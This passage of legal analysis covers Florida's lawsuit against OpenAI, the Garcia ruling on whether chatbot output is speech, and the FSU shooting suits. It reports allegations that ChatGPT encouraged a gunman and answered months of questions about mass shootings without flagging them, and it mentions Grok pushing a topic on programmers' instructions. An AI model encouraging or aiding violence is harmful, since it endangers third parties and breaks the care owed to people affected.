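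Conway sided with the company on that point. A party can usually assert only its own rights, but courts make exceptions for sellers. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Supreme Court let a beer vendor challenge an Oklahoma law on behalf of the young men she could not sell to. Conway thought a chatbot company was in much the same position, because Garcia's suit would restrict what the company's users could receive. OpenAI can cite this part of the order in its favor.

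The users' right would help the company only if the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants compared it to video game characters' dialogue and to conversations on social media, both of which the First Amendment covers. Conway replied that they had to explain how a chatbot resembles those things. The Supreme Court protected video games because they communicate ideas, so she wanted to know what made the chatbot's output expressive. She wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". An LLM, or large language model, underlies both Character A.I. and ChatGPT.

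In cases about flag burning and other wordless protests, the Supreme Court has asked whether the person intended to convey a message. Garcia proposed applying this test to chatbot output and argued that a chatbot intends nothing. Conway agreed with the defendants that courts designed the test for conduct, but she reasoned that since its purpose is to identify conduct that resembles speech, speech itself must also be expressive.

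She concluded that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", and the heading of that part of the order adds "at this stage". She cited another Florida federal judge who had refused to dismiss a case "in its infancy" when no binding authority existed and other courts disagreed. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* fairly calls the result a "punt". To get the whole case dismissed at the start, the defendants needed her to hold that the output was speech. She did not rule that it wasn't speech, and they could have raised the question again once the parties had gathered evidence.

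### What the justices wrote in Moody v. NetChoice

Conway relied heavily on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about Florida and Texas laws that limited large social media platforms' ability to remove or rank users' posts. The majority wrote that a company expresses itself when it compiles other people's posts into a feed according to its own standards. It did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave online, and it sent both cases back to the lower courts.

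Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority but wrote separately about automation. In her view, if a platform's staff write an algorithm to delete posts that support a certain position, the algorithm carries out a human choice, which the First Amendment protects. She was less sure about an algorithm that simply shows each user whatever that user will probably like. She also asked whether any human has chosen to exclude a point of view when a platform's owners "hand the reins" to an AI tool, telling it to remove hateful posts but leaving it to determine what is hateful.

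Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justices Thomas and Gorsuch, asked a similar question about AI decisions that even the programmers cannot explain. Four justices therefore raised doubts about AI and expression, but none answered the question. All four were discussing software that sorts other people's posts rather than software that writes its own text.

Conway thought Character A.I.'s output was closer to the examples whose First Amendment protection Barrett doubted. The free speech group FIRE (2025), which filed a brief in the case, objects that Barrett wrote only for herself and said only that the First Amendment implications "might" be different. Both points are correct, and Conway wrote only one sentence of her own on the comparison.

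*Moody* could help either side in Florida's suit. The state alleges that ChatGPT flatters people and tells them what they want to hear. The more convincingly it proves this, the more ChatGPT looks like the feeds the majority declined to address. OpenAI can answer that it publishes detailed rules for how its models should behave, and those rules look much like the standards that made a platform's feed expressive.

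### The company's choices in building a model

FIRE argues that an LLM transmits its developer's expression because people choose the training text, rate its answers and adjust the model until it produces what they want. FIRE relies on *Hurley*, the 1995 case in which the Supreme Court held that Massachusetts could not force the organizers of a Boston parade to include a group they did not want. Choosing the marchers shaped the parade's message, and FIRE says choosing training material shapes a chatbot's output in the same way.

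CDT and EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025), from two digital rights groups, begins with ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum programmed in the 1960s. ELIZA responded to "my mother" with questions about other family members, and to "my father" with questions about the father himself. The rules Weizenbaum wrote reflected his assumptions, even though he could not predict every reply. The groups also cite Grok, the chatbot on X, which brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. They attribute this to programmers who had instructed it to emphasize the subject. They add that cable companies have First Amendment rights in their choice of channels even though they do not control every program.

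An essay in Lawfare compares AI companies to publishers who set a newspaper's editorial direction, but concedes that models produce some output nobody contemplated. The law professor Dan Burk likens such output to patterns in clouds or the sound in a seashell, where people can find meaning that no one put there.

The argument that chatbot output expresses the company's choices is strong when a reply follows the company's instructions, such as a scripted refusal to discuss an election, but much weaker for the replies in Florida's complaint. CDT and EFF quote OpenAI's rule that its models should not give detailed steps for activities that could harm people. If ChatGPT gives such steps anyway, OpenAI can hardly present them as its editorial judgment. A newspaper keeps its rights when a reporter ignores the editor's instructions, but that case differs because the reporter is a person who meant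 what he wrote.

### Whether someone must intend the words

Garcia's lawyers argued that LLMs are "machines without sentience or cognition" and that the company had to show some intention behind their output. *Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025) develops the same argument. They contend that virtually none of the output of general-purpose models such as GPT-4 is protected speech, because a model only predicts text and nobody uses its words to communicate. They make an exception where a developer directs a model to produce a particular output, so they might well agree with CDT and EFF about Grok. They would not extend the exception to a minor filter, because then any company could turn all of its output into speech by adding one.

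The law professor Salib (2024) reaches a similar result by elimination. Other scholars have suggested that the output must be someone's protected speech, perhaps the programmers' or even the AI's. Salib answers that no one is communicating when ChatGPT produces text.

Goldman, who also criticized the *Bouck* order, finds Conway's doubt baffling. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he writes that stringing words together is the definition of speech, and that she could reasonably have asked only who the speaker was. That definition is too broad, because few people would say that anyone had spoken if a falling shelf knocked Scrabble tiles into a sentence.

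The intent argument also has gaps. The Supreme Court has never required a clear message, and in *Hurley* it gave abstract painting and nonsense verse as examples of protected expression. But a person made each of those works, and courts have not settled whether a person must have chosen the particular words for them to count as speech. Earlier cases offer little help because coherent text nearly always had a human author when they were decided.

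Three youth organizations filed an amicus brief supporting Garcia that drew a comparison to copyright, which does not protect works made without a human author. Grigic summarizes the brief in *TLPC Files Amicus Brief in First U.S. Case*. The comparison is weak because copyright and the First Amendment have different purposes. For example, the First Amendment protects a newspaper that prints a bare fact, even though no one can copyright that fact.

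FIRE has a better reply, based on defamation law. Defamation requires a false statement of fact, so if a chatbot's output is not speech, FIRE says, it cannot defame anyone, and suits like *Walters* and *Starbuck* make no sense. This argument is awkward for plaintiffs but not conclusive, because a state could define "statement" for its own defamation law without deciding what the First Amendment covers.

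### Users' right to receive information

In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023) admit that it may be hard to say whether a company's speech rights cover output it could not predict. They think courts may not have to decide this, because users have speech rights too.

The Supreme Court has protected readers when the writer's own rights were doubtful. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), it struck down a law that required Americans to ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The decision rested on the recipients' rights. Volokh argues that readers of a chatbot's answers deserve similar protection.

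*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) replies that hearing a noise does not make it speech, just as hearing a tree fall does not make the tree a speaker. Atkinson and colleagues likewise say that without speech, a user has nothing to claim a right to. Chatbot output differs in this respect from foreign propaganda, whose writer meant what he wrote.

FIRE imagines a student using AI to research racial integration in the military, and asks whether the government could order every AI system to erase the Tuskegee Airmen, the Black pilots of the Second World War, from its answers. If chatbot output isn't speech, the First Amendment offers the student little protection against that order, which is very hard to accept. Another of FIRE's examples, a ban on using AI to write campaign materials, gives weaker support for treating the output itself as speech, because a candidate who publishes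 a leaflet speaks through it regardless of who drafted it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* likewise says that human speech amplified through an LLM keeps its protection.

Users also express themselves through chatbots. CDT and EFF mention people who ask for a poem or for a polite email about a neighbor's music, where the output is mostly the user's own expression. Sewell wrote his side of the *Game of Thrones* story under invented names, so this argument had some force in *Garcia*. It is weaker in Florida's suit for a user who asks when a student union is busiest and gets a factual answer.

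Goldman notes that relying on listeners' rights has a tactical benefit. A company that relies only on its users' right to receive content does not have to say who created that content, and can still deny being the publisher if someone sues for defamation. Goldman is still uncomfortable celebrating a right to receive content when the listener was allegedly addicted to it and used it to harm himself.

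The users' right is still the better of the two grounds for OpenAI, because it doesn't require the company to have meant any particular sentence. The Tuskegee example also suggests that a rule excluding all chatbot output from First Amendment protection would go too far.

A finding that chatbot output is speech would not end the case. Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025) reports that Garcia's lawyers argued that even if the output was speech, the First Amendment did not protect output this harmful. Calvert expects that protection would defeat most tort claims unless the plaintiff could prove incitement. FIRE cites *Zamora v. Columbia Broadcasting System*, a 1979 case in which a federal judge in Florida rejected a claim that a broadcaster had addicted a boy to televised violence and led him to commit violence. That case is favorable to OpenAI,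 but ChatGPT responds to what each user types, whereas a television network sends everyone the same program.

### Whether courts need evidence to decide

In *A Free Speech Dilemma*, Mwafulirwa (2026) takes a middle position. He argues that courts should examine the evidence in each case, including how much of the training data came from people and whether the user's prompts shaped the result. He believes that current chatbots' output is still linked to people. This approach partly supports Conway's decision to wait. Evidence can show how a company trained and instructed its model, but it can't settle the legal question of whether words that nobody chose are speech.

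Branum (2026), in *If AI Outputs Aren't Speech, Who Has to Prove They're Human?*, raises a practical objection to excluding AI output from First Amendment protection. Ordinary text rarely shows whether a person wrote it, and AI-detection software is unreliable. A government that wanted to regulate only machine-written posts might therefore make everyone online prove they are human, which would threaten anonymous speech. This concern is serious for laws that cover the whole internet, but Branum acknowledges that it does not arise when a law regulates a known chatbot provider. It should carry little weight in Highlands County, where everyone knows that ChatGPT produced the replies.

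### The app as a product, and the claims that survived

Conway then had to decide whether Florida's strict liability law applied to an app. The Florida Supreme Court has adopted a standard legal summary that lists cars, water heaters and chairs as products but does not define "product". Courts generally do not treat ideas or words as products, and they disagree about whether social media platforms are products.

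She drew on *Brookes v. Lyft*, a 2022 decision by a Florida trial court. A Lyft driver had hit the plaintiff, who claimed that the app's design had distracted the driver. The trial court held that the app was a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app itself, not any ideas it expressed.

Conway divided Garcia's allegations the same way. Some concerned content, such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. Others concerned design:

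- The app did not confirm users' ages.
- It gave users no way to report problems.
- Users could not exclude indecent content.
- The characters imitated human habits, such as stuttering or typing "Uhm".

She held that Character A.I. was a product "so far as" the claims arose from defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it. She wrote that conversations with the characters may have harmed Sewell, but that those conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects".

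That reasoning links design to harm very loosely, since no conversation is possible without an app. It fits the missing age check well but the characters' human mannerisms badly, because a chatbot displays those mannerisms in the words it writes. Goldman goes further and calls the distinction illusory, since no one can describe an app's defects without describing what the app does. He also argued that an app cannot be defective for lacking age checks because the First Amendment forbids the government to require them. The Supreme Court has since upheld Texas's age-check requirement for pornographic sites, which makes his argument much weaker, though a general-purpose chatbot is a different kind of service.

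Conway's order dismissed only Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Garcia's claims for product liability, negligence, wrongful death, unjust enrichment and violations of FDUTPA went forward. On negligence, Conway applied a Florida Supreme Court rule that people who create a foreseeable risk to others have a duty to take precautions. She held that releasing the app to the public could create such a risk. Florida's attorney general can use the same rule in Count V.

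The FDUTPA claim alleged that some characters insisted they were real people and that others presented themselves as licensed therapists. Conway accepted the first theory because Garcia had alleged that her son believed the characters were real, but noted that Garcia never specifically alleged that he thought the therapists held licenses. Goldman objects that a character's lines are editorial content, not marketing. OpenAI could raise the same objection to the part of Count III that attacks ChatGPT's human-like language, and its facts are better because calling itself "I" and sounding friendly is very different from insisting that it is a person.

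### The attempted appeal and the settlement

Character Technologies asked Conway for permission to appeal immediately. Federal law allows this when a case depends on a debatable legal question and an early answer could speed up the litigation. FIRE, CDT and EFF supported the request. FIRE warned that early rulings on new technology tend to last, and gave *Zeran* as an example.

Conway denied an immediate appeal in July 2025. She said that the case would go forward even if the appeals court reversed her, and that the appeals judges would have to examine Garcia's factual allegations, according to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025). Her first reason is persuasive because a ruling that the output was speech would not have ended the claims about the missing age check, for example.

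The parties settled in January 2026. No appeals court reviewed Conway's order, and she never returned to the speech question with evidence in front of her.

### Other rulings on the same question

In July 2026, Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI Have Speech Rights?* reported that courts had not yet given definitive guidance. Two rulings that year came close to the question but did not answer it. In *Starbuck*, the Delaware judge did not have to decide what the First Amendment covers because of a temporary concession by Google. In Kentucky's TikTok case, Judge Gabhart was more receptive to First Amendment protection for algorithms than Conway was to protection for chatbot output, but she also put off a ruling on the defense.

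OpenAI's supporters rely mostly on two older decisions. One is *Angelilli v. Activision Blizzard*, in which a federal judge in Illinois rejected claims that the game platform Roblox had addicted a child. He ruled a month before Conway did, and held that the First Amendment applied because people had developed the algorithms, which generated words and images that "its human creators intended". FIRE and Goldman both fault Conway for reaching a different result. But *Angelilli* is of limited help to OpenAI, because the dispute over chatbots is about words that no one specifically intended.

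FIRE's other example is *Kohls v. Bonta*, in which a federal judge in 2024 blocked a California law against deceptive AI-generated election content. FIRE infers that the judge regarded AI output as speech. A simpler explanation is that people who make and share political videos are speaking, whatever tools they use. The case offers little guidance on whether a reply that ChatGPT composes and shows only to the user is speech.

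The suit over the Florida State University shooting could more directly answer whether chatbot output is speech. Law360 reported that a victim's widow is contesting OpenAI's First Amendment defense in that case, which is in federal court.

### What the order is worth in Highlands County

Conway's order will interest the Highlands County judge because it is one of the few decisions that apply Florida tort law and FDUTPA to a chatbot. The judge does not have to follow it, because Conway is a federal trial judge. Where she interpreted Florida law, she was predicting how the state's courts would rule, and a state judge can rely directly on the Florida Supreme Court's decisions. *Brookes* does not bind the judge either, because it came from another trial court.

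The order gives another judge even less to follow on speech, since Conway held only that these defendants had not yet persuaded her that chatbot output is speech. OpenAI can supply the explanation she found missing. It can also assert its own right to speak, which Character Technologies did not do. The state can cite the order for the narrower point that a judge may let claims over a chatbot go forward before deciding whether its output is speech.

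## The Florida State University shooting suits: the defenses OpenAI has raised

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded several others at Florida State University (FSU). Phoenix Ikner, who attended the school, faces two counts of first-degree murder and seven of attempted murder, according to The Star's *Family of Florida mass shooting victim sues OpenAI in US court* (2026). Victims have sued OpenAI in federal court in Tallahassee. In its motions to dismiss, the company defends itself under Florida tort law, which also governs several of the state's counts.

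### The suits and the motions

Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the shooting, filed the first suit, *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*, on May 10, 2026. *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged Role of ChatGPT in Deadly Florida State University* (Agraz, 2026) reports that her suit also names Ikner as a defendant. Two injured bystanders, Elizabeth Mall and Madison Askins, sued separately on July 14, and both complaints open with a quotation from Florida's attorney general. In August another survivor, Reese Gourley, sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies, according to *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026).

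The plaintiffs allege that Ikner talked with ChatGPT for months before the attack, including about mass shootings, guns and the campus. Joshi alleges that the system never flagged or escalated these conversations, according to Claims Journal's *Family of Florida Mass Shooting Victim Suing OpenAI* (2026). Mall and Askins say that ChatGPT encouraged him.

OpenAI disputes this. A spokesman said that ChatGPT gave factual answers available from many public sources and did not promote illegal activity. He also said that after the shooting the company found an account it believed was Ikner's and gave the information to police, Claims Journal reported.

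The spokesman's account cannot defeat the plaintiffs' allegations on a motion to dismiss, but the chat logs might. A federal judge may consider a document outside the complaint if it is central to the claims and nobody disputes that it is genuine. If the logs clearly contradict a plaintiff's description of them, the judge can rely on the logs instead.

In September, OpenAI moved to dismiss Joshi's suit, arguing that it could not have known about Ikner's plan and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October, it asked the court to dismiss three suits over the shooting, arguing that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is neither a product nor defective (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The court does not appear to have ruled on either request as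 of early December 2026.

### Whether OpenAI could have known

OpenAI could mean that none of its employees read Ikner's conversations. That would not defeat a negligence claim, because negligence covers what a careful company should have known as well as what it did know. The Star reported that OpenAI says it notifies police when conversations suggest "an imminent and credible risk of harm", so it must have some way of finding such conversations.

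OpenAI has a better argument if even a careful reader of the conversations would not have expected a shooting. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) makes this case, noting that most people who contemplate suicide never become mass shooters and that someone afraid of school shootings might ask what would happen after one at FSU. Joshi's lawyers, quoted by CyberScoop, respond that the questions "cumulatively" gave reason to think Ikner was planning violence, possibly at his own school. Reason finds an innocent explanation for each question separately, but that does not fully answer a claim about the whole sequence.

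Courts have usually rejected claims that media companies should have foreseen a particular person's violence. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), the parents of three students killed at a Kentucky high school sued companies behind video games, a film and websites that the 14-year-old gunman had used. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky and three nearby states, upheld the dismissal, reasoning that the boy's reaction was too unusual for the companies to have foreseen.

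The companies sued in *James* had never heard from the boy, whereas ChatGPT received Ikner's messages and used them to compose its answers. *James* therefore supports OpenAI's defense less than it would support a film studio's. Courts have not settled whether a company "knows" what only its software has processed, although Judge Seeborg suggested in *Bouck* that it might.

### The duty to prevent someone else's crime

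Even if OpenAI should have foreseen the attack, the plaintiffs must show that it had a legal duty to act. The foreseeable-risk rule that Judge Conway applied in *Garcia* comes from *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992), in which a power company employee had marked an area as safe for digging and a worker's machine hit a live cable there. But *Garcia* concerned harm to the chatbot's user, not a crime the user committed against strangers.

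Florida courts generally do not require one person to control another or to warn that person's potential victims, unless there is a special relationship or the defendant controls the place or instrument involved. In *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), a psychiatrist's patient shot and killed a man, whose parents argued that the psychiatrist should have warned their son. Florida's Third District Court of Appeal ruled for the psychiatrist, partly because therapists cannot reliably predict violence. OpenAI can argue that if a psychiatrist who treated a gunman has no duty to warn, neither does a company whose software exchanged messages with one.

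But the psychiatrist in *Boynton* had only failed to speak. The plaintiffs in the shooting suits say that ChatGPT helped Ikner, and Florida courts are less lenient with people who contribute to a danger. The plaintiffs' best comparison is *Kitchen v. K-Mart Corp.* (1997). K-Mart sold a rifle to a drunk man, who used it to shoot his former girlfriend. The Florida Supreme Court held that a store can be liable for selling a gun to someone it knows or should know is intoxicated.

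In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), the same court considered a suit over the death of a newspaper photo editor who inhaled anthrax sent through the mail. It held that a laboratory working with such dangerous material must take reasonable care to keep criminals from getting it. Under *Kitchen* and *Stevens*, a third party's crime does not automatically excuse the company that supplied the means. But both cases involved physical things that the defendant could keep from a dangerous person, whereas OpenAI can't stop someone from looking up a fact elsewhere.

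The plaintiffs could also cite OpenAI's practice of contacting police. Under Florida's undertaker doctrine, someone who voluntarily takes on a protective task must perform it with reasonable care. The Florida Supreme Court applied this doctrine in *Clay Electric Cooperative v. Johnson* (2003), where a boy walking to his school bus in the dark died near a streetlight that a power company had agreed to maintain. But a plaintiff usually also has to show that the defendant's carelessness increased the danger or that someone relied on the protection. Neither Chabba nor the police seem likely to have relied on OpenAI to identify Ikner.

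*Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (Martin, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs want a system that would alert police to conversations like these. A court would need to weigh the risk of reporting innocent people. Suppose 100,000 people ask a chatbot worrying questions about violence in a year, and five of them are planning an attack. A filter that catches all five but wrongly flags 1% of the others would also report about 1,000 innocent people. OpenAI could still have a duty to report, but this risk is a reason to limit that duty to conversations that show a fairly clear plan.

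Joshi also accuses OpenAI of failing to warn the public about ChatGPT's risks. This claim seems weaker than the claim that OpenAI failed to alert police, because a public warning that ChatGPT might assist an attacker would have given Chabba no practical way to protect himself. A warning on Ikner's screen also wouldn't have helped much if he already intended to hurt people.

### Causation

The plaintiffs must also prove that the shooting, or at least some of their injuries, would probably not have happened without OpenAI's carelessness. Joshi's complaint calls ChatGPT's unsafe condition a substantial factor in her husband's death, according to CyberScoop. OpenAI's reply that the same information was widely available is strongest on this point. Reason magazine also calls it silly to think that Ikner would have abandoned the attack if ChatGPT had refused to answer.

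That reply works better against the allegations about information than those about encouragement. Ikner could have found a fact about campus on a website, but a website would not have talked with him for months and adapted to what he said. If the logs show that ChatGPT strengthened his resolve, the fact that he could have found the same information elsewhere would not be a complete defense. Proving what changed his mind would still be hard, and he can refuse to testify while he faces murder charges.

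OpenAI can also argue that Ikner's decision to shoot people broke the chain of causation. Under Florida law, a later crime breaks the chain only if it was not foreseeable. In *Vining v. Avis Rent-A-Car Systems* (1977), the Florida Supreme Court let someone injured by a car thief proceed with a suit against the rental company that had left the car unlocked with the key in the ignition. If Ikner's attack was foreseeable, OpenAI could still be liable even though he acted deliberately.

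OpenAI has used the same basic argument in a case where nobody was physically hurt. An insurer sued it in Chicago for allegedly practicing law without a license, after people used ChatGPT to prepare faulty court filings. Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the judge the insurer should direct its complaint at those users. The argument is somewhat easier to accept in the Chicago case, because a person who files a court document has the chance and the responsibility to check it first.

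### Product or information

The plaintiffs' strict liability claims depend on ChatGPT being a product, but the victims do not need to have used it. In *West v. Caterpillar Tractor Co.* (1976), the Florida Supreme Court extended strict liability to bystanders after a road grader struck a pedestrian.

OpenAI can draw on *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 1991. Two people needed liver transplants after they consulted *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, then picked and ate wild mushrooms. They sued the American publisher, saying that the book was defective because it misidentified deadly species. The court held that product liability covers a book as a physical object but not the ideas and expression in it. The judges worried that strict liability would discourage people from sharing ideas and theories.

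The plaintiffs in *Winter* cited cases in which courts had treated faulty aviation charts as products. The judges accepted those cases but compared a chart to a compass, a technical tool, and thought the mushroom book was more like a manual on how to use a compass. They also said that software might be a product if it fails to work as designed. That remark is not a holding, because it was not necessary to the decision, but the plaintiffs in the Florida State suits can use it.

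Florida's Second District Court of Appeal had taken a similar approach in *Cardozo v. True* (1977). A woman became ill after eating a piece of a raw plant while preparing a recipe from a cookbook, and she sued the bookstore. The court held that a bookseller's implied warranty ordinarily covers the physical book and not the author's advice. *Cardozo* carries more weight than *Winter* in Highlands County because it is a Florida appellate decision. But it was a warranty case against a shop that had not written the recipe, so it does not decide whether a chatbot's maker is strictly liable for the chatbot's replies.

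ChatGPT resembles the mushroom book when it answers a user's factual question. But ChatGPT writes each reply for one person and can take account of what that person has already revealed, whereas Putnam sold every reader the same text and learned nothing about who was reading. The plaintiffs can argue that failing to react to what a user has revealed is a defect in the tool, much as a smoke detector is defective if it doesn't go off when there is smoke.

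Another difference that favors OpenAI is that the mushroom book was wrong, whereas OpenAI says ChatGPT's answers to Ikner were factual. If they were, the alleged defect is that ChatGPT answered him at all. The plaintiffs want safeguards that would keep ChatGPT out of conversations that "support or encourage user interest in harm to self or others" (complaint, quoted in Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*). A jury would have to evaluate what ChatGPT wrote to decide whether it lacked such a safeguard.

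The product theory is therefore weaker here than in *Garcia*, where some of the alleged defects, such as the missing age check, did not depend on what the chatbot wrote. It is strongest for the missing alert system, because OpenAI could add one without changing ChatGPT's replies, although the system would still have to interpret what users write.

Congress could settle the question by passing the AI LEAD Act, a bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley that, according to Bloomberg Government, would apply product liability law to AI systems. OpenAI might cite the bill as a sign that existing product liability law does not cover them. That would be weak evidence, since legislators often propose bills to clarify a disputed point, and a proposal in Congress has little bearing on what Florida's common law already covers.

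### Free speech and the murder manual

OpenAI's argument about the criminal use of factual information is partly about duty and causation, and it also raises a First Amendment issue. Joshi argued in an October brief that the First Amendment cannot shield the company's conduct, according to Law360. The word "conduct" matters because the First Amendment gives much less protection to careless acts than to speech.

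A law can face First Amendment scrutiny even if the government describes it as regulating conduct. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court considered a law against giving material support to foreign terrorist groups. Human rights advocates wanted to teach two such groups to resolve disputes peacefully. The government argued that the law regulated conduct, but the Court applied demanding scrutiny because the advocates would have violated it by communicating a message. The Court still upheld the law, relying heavily on national security and foreign affairs.

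Under that approach, Joshi's description fits the failure to alert police, since calling the police would not have required ChatGPT to write anything different. It fits the replies poorly, because if a jury awards damages over ChatGPT's answer to a question, OpenAI is liable for the answer itself. If a court treats the answer as speech, which Conway left undecided in *Garcia*, the plaintiffs would have to explain why the Constitution does not protect it.

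Incitement is a possible but poor fit. Its requirements of intent, imminence and likelihood come from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), which overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had spoken of "revengeance" at a rally. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the Court protected an antiwar demonstrator who shouted about taking the street "later", because his words at most urged illegal action at some indefinite future time.

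Much of Ikner's alleged conversation would fail the imminence requirement because it took place long before the attack. Mall and Askins also describe the days and hours just before the shooting, and the last exchanges might come closer to meeting it. A personal conversation may be more likely to influence a listener than a speech to a crowd. But *Brandenburg* also requires intent. Nobody at OpenAI wanted Ikner to shoot anyone, so a court would have to decide whether a model can direct words toward a crime in the sense the test requires.

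The plaintiffs have a better argument under *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, a 1997 Fourth Circuit decision. Paladin published *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. A man used the book to plan and commit three murders in Maryland, and the victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding and abetting him. The trial judge ruled for the publisher because the book did not meet the *Brandenburg* test. The appeals court reversed, holding that the First Amendment does not protect someone who intentionally helps a criminal by giving instructions. The judges thought detailed instructions were very different from the abstract advocacy of crime that *Brandenburg* protects.

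To get an early ruling on the First Amendment, Paladin took the unusual step of letting the court assume that it had intended to help criminals and had known that some readers would use the book to commit murder. OpenAI has made no such concession, and it says it trains its models to refuse requests that would meaningfully enable violence. The Fourth Circuit also warned that the First Amendment may sometimes prevent liability if a publisher merely knew or could foresee that a reader might misuse information. Since Joshi's main theory is that OpenAI should have foreseen the danger, *Rice* supports her case less than its facts suggest.

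In one respect, however, a chatbot conversation is harder to defend than a manual, because the user can reveal his plans before the chatbot answers. Paladin sold its book to strangers and never learned what any reader planned. A librarian who tells a visitor when a building is busy has done nothing wrong. But if the visitor has just said he plans to shoot people there, the librarian who answers may be helping him commit a crime, even if the opening hours are on the door. The comparison is difficult for the plaintiffs because the librarian understands the visitor, while it remains disputed whether anyone at OpenAI knew enough to be responsible in the same way.

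An Eleventh Circuit case helps the plaintiffs with that problem. In *Braun v. Soldier of Fortune Magazine* (1992), a magazine ran a classified advertisement offering a "gun for hire", and a man who answered it arranged a murder in Georgia. The victim's sons sued for negligence and did not have to prove that the magazine wanted anyone to die. The court upheld their award, holding that the First Amendment allows liability if a publisher could tell from the advertisement itself, without investigating, that it posed a clear and unreasonable danger to the public.

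The federal judges in Tallahassee must follow *Braun* where it applies, but that case concerned commercial speech, which gets less protection than other lawful speech. ChatGPT's replies to Ikner did not advertise anything. If a judge extended *Braun* to those replies, the test would be whether the conversation itself made the danger clear. OpenAI would then have reasonable protection for answers to ordinary questions but would be exposed to liability if Ikner had made his intentions plain.

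### Whether OpenAI invokes Section 230

Law360's summaries of the September and October motions do not mention Section 230, but they give only the main arguments, so OpenAI may have raised the statute as well. According to Agraz, the plaintiffs argue that Section 230 does not cover responses that ChatGPT itself generates.

If OpenAI left out Section 230, it may have wanted to avoid a damaging precedent in a case it could win on duty or causation. That may also explain why it did not raise the statute in *Walters*. OpenAI could still plead Section 230 in its answer.

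OpenAI says the facts in ChatGPT's replies were publicly available. That would not settle whether Section 230 protects the company, because it does not show that ChatGPT copied the replies from any source.

OpenAI could still raise Section 230 against the state even if it left the defense out of its Tallahassee motions, because the state's Highlands County suit is a separate case with a different plaintiff.

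### Which arguments carry over to the state's suit

OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is not a product applies almost completely to the state's suit as well. If the argument is right, the state's two strict liability counts fail, no matter who was hurt. The First Amendment argument also applies wherever the state attacks what ChatGPT wrote, because the Constitution limits an attorney general at least as much as it limits a private plaintiff. That argument helps OpenAI little against the claims about false advertising and children's data.

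The argument that OpenAI could not have known about Ikner matters much more in the private suits, because Joshi must connect the company's carelessness to one man's attack. The Florida Attorney General (2026) cites the shooting in the state's complaint as one of many examples, alongside suicides, overdoses and addiction. The state can therefore argue that OpenAI knew some users would turn violent, even if it could not have identified Ikner. That is easier to prove but makes the claim less specific, and a court may doubt that a general risk of misuse creates a duty to everyone in Florida.

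The state can also seek civil penalties and an injunction under FDUTPA without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death, because those remedies punish or stop a practice. FDUTPA does not apply to a claim "for personal injury or death", so the state cannot use it to recover for the deaths and injuries at FSU. Joshi's brief on free speech and her evidence about her husband's death would therefore be of little direct use on the FDUTPA counts.

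The state's negligence and strict liability counts have a weakness that the private suits avoid. Those claims normally require an injured plaintiff, and under Florida law a dead person's claim belongs to the representative of the estate. The Florida Attorney General says the state seeks damages "on behalf of the people of Florida". OpenAI can challenge whether the state itself was injured, or whether it can sue over injuries to residents who can bring their own cases.

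A Florida court has previously rejected a government suit over shootings committed by other people. In *Penelas v. Arms Technology* (2001), the Third District upheld the dismissal of Miami-Dade County's case against gun manufacturers. The county wanted to recover the public costs of gun violence and change how the companies designed and sold guns. The judges said the county was trying to regulate firearms through the courts. The attorney general is in a stronger position than the county was because Florida statutes expressly let him sue over public nuisances and unfair trade practices. *Penelas* still helps OpenAI against the claims that rest only on common law.

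A decision from Tallahassee would be only persuasive authority in Highlands County, and the Highlands judge might rule first. An appeal could have much more effect, because the Eleventh Circuit can send unsettled questions of Florida law to the Florida Supreme Court, as it did with the question about laboratories in *Stevens*. If the Eleventh Circuit asked whether ChatGPT is a product, the Florida Supreme Court's answer would bind the judge in the state's case.

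## Florida's injunction motion: court orders on what ChatGPT says and who may use it

On September 28, 2026, a few weeks after the case returned to Highlands County, Florida asked the judge for a temporary injunction, which would bind OpenAI while the lawsuit is pending. The June complaint seeks permanent orders, which the state can get only by winning. A temporary injunction could require OpenAI to change ChatGPT before any court has found that the company broke the law.

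### The orders and OpenAI's response

Stan (2026), in *Florida asks a court to stop OpenAI building new AI models*, describes six orders. The state wants the court to stop OpenAI from:

1. developing new AI models without independent safety guardrails
2. letting minors in Florida use ChatGPT
3. collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards
4. misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy
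5. giving ChatGPT a human-like manner, including first-person language
6. having ChatGPT prolong conversations to keep users engaged

The first two would bind Altman as well as the company, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

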